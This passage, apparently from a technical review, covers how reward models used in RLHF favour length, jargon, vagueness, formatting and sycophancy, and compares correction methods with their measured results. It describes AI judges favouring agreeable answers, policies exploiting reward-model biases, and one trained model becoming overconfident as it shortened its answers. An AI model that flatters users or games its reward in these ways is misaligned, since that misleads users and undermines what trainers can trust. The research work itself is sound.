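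Rewriting twice still doesn't guarantee that the content stays fixed. In the researchers' example for length, the shorter version says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so a reader might prefer it for the advice. The researchers' instructions for vagueness change the content on purpose, since one version mentions many aspects briefly and the other explains a single aspect in depth. In such cases, researchers have to rely on human choices to tell which version is better.

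### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about language research. Three people judged each pair. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the researchers did it. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

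Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with the stronger feature minus the score of the other version in pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the stronger version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model chooses the version with more of the feature, and one can compute the same figure for people. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority choose differently.

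| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |

(The figure for length follows from the others and the reported average of 39.4%.)

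Two of these rows are easy to misread without the human figures. People chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so the 89.5% skew for lists doesn't show a severe bias. They chose jargon only 20.9% of the time, so the models' 47.5% skew shows a bias towards jargon even though it is close to even. By this comparison, the reward models favoured length, jargon and vagueness too much, but didn't favour sycophancy more than people did.

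Miscalibration is harder to interpret. Two judges who each choose the agreeable version half of the time, but in unrelated pairs, have the same skew and still disagree in 50% of cases. Miscalibration for sycophancy, at 40.6%, is not far below that. The human raters also disagreed with one another. The study scores agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three raters tossing coins would average 75%. The raters averaged 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length, although they could also call a tie, which lowers the score. Much of the miscalibration on these two features may therefore be noise in the human labels. This noise would also pull the human skew towards 50%, so the true gap for length could be larger than the one in the table.

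Language models acting as judges did worse on sycophancy. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. GPT-4o had instructions to validate the user's view without overdoing it, and most of the opinions have no correct answer. The result therefore shows a preference for warm agreement, which may not extend to agreement with false beliefs. It still matters for training because developers often use such judges to label preference data.

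### How far the training data explain the biases

The researchers then looked for these features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair had a list structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

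This explanation fits jargon well, since even a small bonus can decide the choice in a matched pair. It fits length and vagueness less well. Their correlations with human choices were about the same in the training sample as in the test, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. Something else must have led the reward models to favour length, perhaps a feature that often accompanies it in the training data. The imbalance was largest for lists, where the reward models' preferences already matched people's.

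### Repair by added counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward models' bias toward a feature, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for lists and jargon they also included some ordinary pairs. Because the feature appears only in the rejected answer of each edited pair, training lowers its weight in the score.

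| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The average score on RewardBench hardly changed. A combined version with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three skews and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

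The rise in miscalibration for sycophancy and lists is small enough to be chance, but the method gives a reason to expect it. The added pairs all favor responses without the feature, so they teach a penalty even where the reward model had no excess preference to remove. The 500 pairs that taught a reward model to prefer bold text were similarly one-sided. The study did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

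### Whether length bias has changed sign

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models: four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school maths question in GSM8K, a Llama model wrote a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should score both correct versions above the wrong one.

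The table shows how often that happened. It also gives the correlation between score and length among 64 ordinary answers to the same prompt, first for general requests from AlpacaEval and then for GSM8K.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.30 |
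| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.03 |

The sign does change in the first two columns. Expanding the correct solution raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 34 points and lowered that of the newer models by 8 to 25. DeBERTa reached 83.7% mostly by choosing the longer text, since it did no better than chance when the solutions were equally long. The researchers suggest that the developers of the newer models overcorrected when they chose training data to remove a preference for length.

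The drop in accuracy could also be because long solutions are harder to score. Verbose wrong answers would have helped to separate this explanation from a length penalty, since a penalty would make them lose more often, but the study has none. It does find that removing a length-related component of the score restores much of the lost accuracy, which supports the penalty explanation.

The other columns show no general reversal. On AlpacaEval, three of the four newer models still score longer answers slightly higher. On GSM8K, their scores barely correlate with length when answers vary naturally, so the penalty appears mainly when someone stretches a solution to nearly three times its length. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, all five correlations are positive, from 0.27 to 0.37 for the three newer 8B models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. But these correlations pool answers to different prompts, some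 of which call for longer answers. Overall, length bias is weaker in these newer models than in DeBERTa, and its direction depends on the task.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The repair in *One Bias After Another* needs no retraining. It works on $h$, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. The researchers average this list over the verbose solutions and over the concise ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. The result, $p$, is a direction that stands for verbosity. They then remove whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

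$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum $r = w\cdot h + b$, removing the direction $p$ from $h$ changes the score to $r' = r - (p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. For example, suppose $p\cdot h$ is 6 for a verbose solution and 1 for a concise one, and $w\cdot p$ is −0.3. The direction lowers the verbose solution's score by 1.8 points and the concise one's by 0.3, so removing it raises the verbose solution's score by 1.5 points relative to the concise one's. The same step works whether a reward model favors or penalizes length.

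Removing the length direction raised how often the Allen Institute's model preferred the verbose correct solution from 56.2% to 75.5%, and how often the Qwen 8B model did from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork's Llama model improved by only 2 points, which could be chance. DeBERTa fell to 46.6%, about the level of guessing, because it lost its preference for length and had little else to guide its choice. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

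The benefit was smaller when the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after the repair. On AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length, answers chosen with the repaired score won more often than those chosen with the original score for four of the five models. For the Allen Institute's model, they won only 46% of the time.

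### Hedging, answer order and familiar style

The same study tested whether reward models penalise expressions of doubt by comparing plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A doubtful wrong answer should score above a confident wrong one, but Skywork's Llama model scored the doubtful one higher on only 0.7% of maths questions. When only the correct answer began with the phrase, the five models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. Removing a direction for hedging brought this loss close to zero, and the models still tended to score the plain version higher when they ranked the answers correctly.

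The strength of the repair must be chosen carefully. In a related test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured how well the reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with whether it had ranked the answers correctly. Removing the full direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model, whose preference for confidence evidently carried useful information.

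When a question lists several options, the position of the correct one affects reward models' accuracy. The order of two answers can't affect them, because they score one answer at a time. On maths questions, DeBERTa was 37 points more accurate when the correct option came last, and Skywork's Llama model was 24 points more accurate when it came first. The repair reduced these gaps to 9 and 19 points, respectively.

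*One Bias After Another* tested for style bias with ordinary answers instead of matched pairs. For each of ten language models, it measured how much more likely each answer was under that model than under the other nine, per byte, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlations was only about 0.1. The strongest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. All five reward models, including DeBERTa, favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, so that text may just be better. The study treats the correlations as a bias towards familiar styles, but it didn't hold quality fixed.

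### Why sycophancy resists the linear repair

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the question. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Any switch to the user's answer is therefore an effect of the suggestion. The Qwen 8B model switched on 24% of these questions, Skywork's Llama model on 31%, the smallest Skywork model on 43%, the Allen Institute's model on 58% and DeBERTa on 63%.

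They then built a direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't, and removed it. On general-knowledge questions, the rate at which the Allen Institute's model gave in to wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On maths questions, it gave in to wrong suggestions more often, with the rate rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

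The direction represents agreement of any kind, so removing it also removes the reward for agreeing with a user who is right. A more precise fix would need a direction for unwarranted agreement alone. The researchers looked for one by training a simple classifier on the activations and scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating verbose from concise solutions, and removing one direction usually brought the score close to chance. It scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones, even before a direction was removed. *One Bias After Another* therefore classes sycophancy as a complex bias that a single linear direction can't isolate.

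This is a limit of one kind of repair, and part of the measured loss is debatable. When a reward model can't answer a question, there is some reason for its score to favor the user's suggestion, but one can also argue that the score shouldn't depend on the user's guess at all. The repair fell short even by that standard, because every model still favored many wrong suggestions on questions it could answer.

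### What RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench add

A matched pair shows whether a feature raises a reward model's score, and RM-Bench shows whether it raises the score more than correctness does. For 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, maths and code, Liu and colleagues collected a good answer and a bad one, mostly from GPT-4o. They made three versions of each answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons the good answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the bad answer is more elaborate.

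A reward model that ignored style would score equally well on all three levels. When the benchmark launched in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On the hard comparisons, where style and correctness conflicted, it therefore chose the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. Some preference for detail may be reasonable on general-knowledge questions, where the concise answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones over 350, but it shouldn't outweigh a factual error.

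*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for the hard comparisons. The best of the five reward models tested, a small Skywork V2 model, scored 60.0%, and editing its final layer raised this to 66.9%. These figures aren't evidence of an improvement since 2024. The InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 45.1% in the earlier study and 58.3% in this one, so the two studies probably selected or averaged the comparisons differently.

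JudgeBiasBench covers more features. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, started from pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, where people had chosen the better answer. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to weaken each of seven features, including length, sycophancy and polished formatting, in the better answer and strengthen it in the worse one. Two other tests add a statement of gender or race to the better answer, and three more apply only to judges that see both answers at once. The score is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong, so lower is better.

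| Judge or reward model | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | All nine shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | 23.3% |

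The two Skywork V2 models were the best of seven reward models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was the best of eleven judges. Claude's published overall figure of 10.2% includes the three extra tests. The 8.5% is calculated from the results for the nine features both groups were tested on.

The direction of the Allen Institute model's length bias also differed between tests. It penalised verbose maths solutions more than any other model in *One Bias After Another*, yet here it often switched to the worse answer when that answer became longer. Its accuracy before the rewriting didn't reveal how sensitive it was to the nine features. It scored 83.1%, against 83.0% for Skywork's V2 Llama model, but was twice as sensitive.

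The rewrites seem to have changed more than the intended feature. They were meant to favour the worse answer, but nearly half of the choices that Skywork's V2 Llama model had originally got wrong (243 of 510) became correct. Another 288 choices went from correct to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A filter may explain some of this. After most of the rewrites, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had chosen, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs. This removes pairs in which the rewrite made the worse answer better, but also pairs in which the added length misled Gemini. A strong judge gets the remaining pairs right, so they may be easier for other models too.

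## Methods for correcting the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model by changing the comparisons it learns from, the way it learns, or the scores it gives after training. To remove the reward for length but keep the reward for content, a method must assume something about how the two are related, and methods differ considerably in what they assume.

### Rewriting the training pairs

The WebGPT reward model lost nearly all of its accuracy when pairs were discarded until length no longer predicted the choice. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, added rewritten pairs instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but changed the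 content, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information. This produced about 945,000 pairs, and a classifier checked that the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers shorten A to B's length without changing what it says, or lengthen B in the same way, and score the pair again. If the preference flips in more than half of these rewrites, they attribute the original preference to length. This happened in 47% of pairs. In the new training data, they label the shortened A as worse than B. They also label original answers as better than equally long versions with degraded content, so that the reward model can learn from something other than length.

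The labels on the shortened answers are the weakest part of this method. The original label favoured A, and the preference for B comes from a reward model that may itself be biased. A reward model that measured only length would have no basis for choosing between answers of equal length, so it would reverse the preference about half the time, which is close to the 47% the researchers found.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the new pairs. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have lost its preference for length without learning to recognise the better answer. All five reward models in the study also scored close to guessing on the first version of RewardBench, between 48.6% and 50.6%. Fine-tuning only a small set of added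 weights left accuracy on the Arena votes almost unchanged, at 24.8%.

The policies did better than expected from these figures. PPO with the corrected reward model produced answers 45% shorter than PPO with the original one. The length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. The second increase is more convincing because automated judges usually favour longer answers. Shortness alone doesn't explain it, since a policy trained with an older correction, ODIN, wrote equally short answers and won only 11.3% of comparisons. It remains unclear how a reward model that performs no better than chance on RewardBench could train a better policy.

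### Separate scores for length and quality

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and then threw one away. They combined the two as a "product of experts", which multiplies their verdicts. For two Bradley-Terry models, multiplying the odds means adding the score gaps:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\text{main}} + \Delta r_{\text{bias}}\big).$$

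If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the bias model scores the longer one 0.41 points higher, that difference fully accounts for the raters' preference, so the main model can score both answers the same. PPO then uses only the main model.

To steer the bias model towards crude patterns such as length, the researchers made it small (560 million parameters, against 7 billion for the main model), gave it a higher learning rate, and added random noise to its input to disrupt the meaning. However, the loss has no term for length, so the bias model can learn anything that is easy to detect. When they varied its size, its accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer answer matches the human choice for about 58% of pairs in a test split of the same dialogues. A large bias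 model therefore learns a good deal besides length, and the correction may remove useful features from the main model along with the bias.

In the human evaluation on Anthropic's dialogues, the corrected policy scored 57% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. Its answers were 15% shorter than ordinary PPO's but 14% longer than the SFT model's. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias without eliminating it, and that their human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

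According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, ODIN, a 2024 design by Lichang Chen and others, gives the reward model two output layers, one for length and one for quality, and uses the Pearson correlation to measure how reward depends on length. That correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss a curved relation.

Later re-implementations of ODIN gave conflicting results. In Kim and colleagues' study, the ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the SFT model it started from. *Bias Fitting* found that ODIN improved on an ordinary reward model in all four of its comparisons, though by less than 1 point in three. Both studies used ODIN as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its designers would have.

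### A fitted curve for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per word or character, which assumes that every extra word earns the same bonus. *Bias Fitting* measures the shape of the bonus first. The researchers train an ordinary reward model, then a small second network that sees only an answer's length and learns to predict its reward. In the last stage they train the reward model to keep predicting human choices while making its scores unrelated to that prediction:

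$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r,\, f(|y|)\big)\big|.$$

Here $f(|y|)$ is the second network's prediction and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. The two networks train alternately for eight steps each, so that the second can track the bias as its shape changes.

On Anthropic's dialogues, the fitted reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Suppose the length bonus is 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing for further tokens. A fixed penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bonus for answers of up to 100 tokens, but it puts a 300-token answer 2 points behind a 100-token one, even though both received the same bonus.

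The table shows how often the ordinary and corrected reward models agreed with human choices.

| Human choice | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | Gemma2-9B, ordinary | Gemma2-9B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Shorter answer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

*Bias Fitting* argues that the drop in the first row doesn't mean the reward model has become worse at judging content, and this seems right. A length bonus favors the better answer whenever that answer is longer, so removing the bonus must lower accuracy on those pairs unless the model also gets better at judging content. Likewise, a correction that doesn't lower accuracy on those pairs may not have removed much of the length bias.

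Relabeling 8,000 pairs with the corrected reward models and training on them with DPO also produced better policies. The Qwen policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Gemma's rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. The method's main weakness is that it aims for zero correlation between reward and predicted length bonus. If longer answers in the data contain more of what people wanted, the loss also pushes down the reward for that content.

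### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length, and estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length. With $\hat r(|y|)$ for that average, the corrected gap between two answers is

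$$\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big].$$

Here is an invented example with six answers of two lengths.

| Answer | Words | Score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 300 | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| E | 300 | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
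| F | 300 | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |

Before the correction, F scores 0.6 points higher than C, which corresponds to a 65% preference for F. Afterwards, C scores 0.2 points higher, and the preference for F drops to 45%. Real answers come in every length, so Huang and colleagues use local regression. For each length, they fit a line through the scores of answers of similar length, weighting the closest ones most. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

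The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If the 300-word answers above are 0.8 points better because they say more, the correction removes that advantage. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bonus, but the right amount can't be determined from the scores alone. The regression also pools answers to different prompts, so if questions that call for long answers happen to receive high scores, it counts the difference as a bonus for length.

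Across 33 reward models, the best variant of Huang and colleagues' correction method raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points (the paper's text and chart disagree about which variant). A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character raised them by 2.18 points. Local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21. Huang and colleagues also applied local regression to the number of headings, lists and bold passages, which raised scores by 1.86 points.

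They then trained two language models with DPO on answers ranked by two reward models. Across the four pairings of language model and reward model, local regression raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.8 to 9.6 points compared with using the original scores. The fixed penalty raised it by 3.1 to 8.2 points, so this far simpler correction gave much of the benefit.

### Replacing activations that track formatting

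Some neurons in a reward model respond to an answer's length and formatting. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) use 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the overlap in wording between question and answer. Most of these neurons are in the early layers. When the reward model scores a new answer, their method, CIRM, replaces each of these neurons' activity with its median value, as if every answer had the same amount of the feature.

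In one example, a long answer with bold text explains autumn leaves with an invented "autumn hormone", while a short, plain answer gives the correct explanation. The original reward model, FsfairX, scored the wrong answer 0.016 points higher. With CIRM, the correct answer scored 0.063 points higher.

The researchers compared CIRM with local regression on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style.

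| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX (7B) | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

The gap between the easy and hard columns measures the bias, and local regression nearly closes it for GRM. On FsfairX, local regression overcorrects, and the reward model ends up favouring the plainer answer. CIRM leaves a gap of about 40 points in both models, so it removed very little of the preference for style. Shinoda and colleagues interpret the results differently, counting the losses in the easy column against local regression and presenting CIRM as a way to avoid the trade-off. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. The researchers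 chose how many neurons to change using the same 500 examples that they used to find the neurons, and they acknowledge a risk of overfitting.

Training policies with DPO on CIRM's rankings nevertheless raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while the length of the answers hardly changed. With FsfairX, the share of training pairs in which the longer answer won didn't fall (63.2% before CIRM and 63.4% after), so a weaker preference for length can't explain the gains there. A fixed length penalty gave higher length-controlled win rates than CIRM in every combination, but it lowered the ordinary win rates. Which method looks better depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers one considers legitimate.

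### Editing the output layer for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, changes only the weights $w$ that turn the reward model's internal list of numbers $h$ into a score. For each of seven attributes it finds a direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as the attribute increases, and reduces the weight in that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

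With $\lambda = 1$, this gives the same scores as removing the direction from $h$, the correction that *One Bias After Another* used. The new parts are how BiasReducer finds the directions, how far it edits along each, and how it chooses which edits to use.

The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small network learns to detect each one from measurable differences between ordinary answers. For every attribute except hedging, it also learns from rewrites that strengthen or weaken the attribute. For each attribute, the researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, the method then ranks the edits by how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. This step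 needs answers and scores, but not human choices. Using 100 examples led to the same choice of edit as using the full dataset in 89% of trials.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. The models agreed with the voters 32.8% of the time on average. Retraining with extra pairs raised this to 37.6%, and BiasReducer raised it to 50.8%. The gains from BiasReducer varied widely, with RM-Mistral-7B rising from 20.3% to 56.1%, InternLM2 rising from 50.7% to 69.6%, and the other three staying below 50%.

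The researchers selected these votes by their outcome, which limits what the figures show. Suppose voters pick the longer answer in 60% of similar pairs, and nothing else about the answers predicts their choice. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would be right 60% of the time overall but score 0% on this test. One that always chose the shorter answer would be right only 40% of the time overall but score 100% on the test. The results therefore show that the reward models' preference for longer, more formatted answers became weaker, but not that the models now agree with voters more often. The Arena test by Kim and colleagues has the same limitation. Also reporting accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won, as *Bias Fitting* does, would address it.

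Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers.

| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Words per answer | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| | Quality (1 to 10) | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Words per answer | 301 | 318 | 291 |
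| | Quality (1 to 10) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The edit prevented most or all of the growth in length and lowered sycophancy below its starting level, without reducing quality. But both runs used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had improved most on the Arena votes. The lower sycophancy ratings also don't show that the policies still agree with users who are right. BiasReducer's sycophancy edit is a single direction, like the one in *One Bias After Another* that failed to separate sycophancy from agreement with users who are right.

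### Rewards made of named criteria

Each of these methods has to find the bias before correcting it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build a reward whose parts have names from the start. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document about how the model should behave, into 329 separate criteria. Examples include overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. For the experiments they kept 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the answers differed. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

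$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

To score sycophancy, the grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes. If a cook correctly says that pasta takes longer to cook at 3,000 metres, a model that would give the same answer without seeing the cook's claim isn't being sycophantic when it agrees. This method separates warranted from unwarranted agreement, which a single direction for agreement can't do, but it requires extra answers for every score.

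Gaebler and colleagues fitted the reward's weights to rankings of candidate answers, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive. The fitted reward was therefore higher for the more sycophantic of two answers that scored equally on everything else. They corrected this by constraining the sign of the weight so that sycophancy could only lower the reward. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics absent from training.

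The rankings came from language models following the constitution, so the positive weight is not direct evidence about human raters. It does indicate that the labels contained an incentive for sycophancy despite the written principles. The ranking models may have learned to favor sycophancy in earlier training, which could include human preferences. As with the regression on human choices by Sharma and colleagues, the sycophantic answers might also have been better in some way that none of the 89 criteria measures, and the weight on sycophancy would then reflect that advantage. Constraining the sign is reasonable in either case, since a developer can know that sycophancy shouldn't earn points without knowing why the labels reward it.

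A second experiment used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models reproduced most of the bias, while the reward built from criteria reproduced much less, presumably because the bias could enter only through those criteria. However, this method relies heavily on the grader. The model in training both scored the criteria and ranked the answers, so weaknesses in its judgment can affect the reward twice. Policies can also exploit written criteria, as happened in the earlier experiments with rubric-based training.

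### What the methods need to know, and how researchers tested them

Most of these methods work only on biases that someone has already identified. The product of experts does not require this, but it removes whatever a small network can easily learn, whether or not it is a bias.

| Method | What developers must supply | Policy test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Length as the target, and a model to rewrite answers | PPO |
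| Product of experts (Shen and colleagues) | No named bias, only the assumption that it is easy to learn | PPO |
| ODIN | Length as the target | PPO, DPO and best-of-8 in re-implementations |
| Fitted curve (*Bias Fitting*) | Length as the target | Best-of-8 and DPO |
| Local regression (Huang and colleagues) | A feature to count, and a batch of scored answers | DPO |
| CIRM (Shinoda and colleagues) | Five features to count, and 500 examples | DPO |
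| BiasReducer (Liu and colleagues) | Seven attributes, rewrites for most of them, and preference data | Best-of-N and GRPO, with one of five reward models |
| Named criteria (Gaebler and colleagues) | A full list of criteria, and the sign of any unwanted one | SFT on the highest-scoring answers |

Every method in the table has therefore been tested on a policy at least once, but several results come only from rankings. These include the local regression's results for headings, lists and bold text, and BiasReducer's results for four of its five reward models.

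The kind of policy test also matters. In the DPO experiments, the corrected reward model labelled a fixed set of answers once, so the policy could not generate new answers that exploited the remaining errors. A bias that seems nearly gone after DPO on fixed data could still grow over further rounds with fresh answers, as bold text did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Of the methods here, only the rewritten pairs, the product of experts, ODIN and BiasReducer have been tested with a policy that kept generating new answers while being optimized against the corrected score.

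## What happens to the other biases when one is removed

Correcting for length can shorten a policy's answers but make the policy worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it got more trivia questions wrong while claiming to be slightly more certain. They call this bias substitution, meaning that the policy shifts from raising its score through the corrected feature to raising it through another that the reward model also favours.

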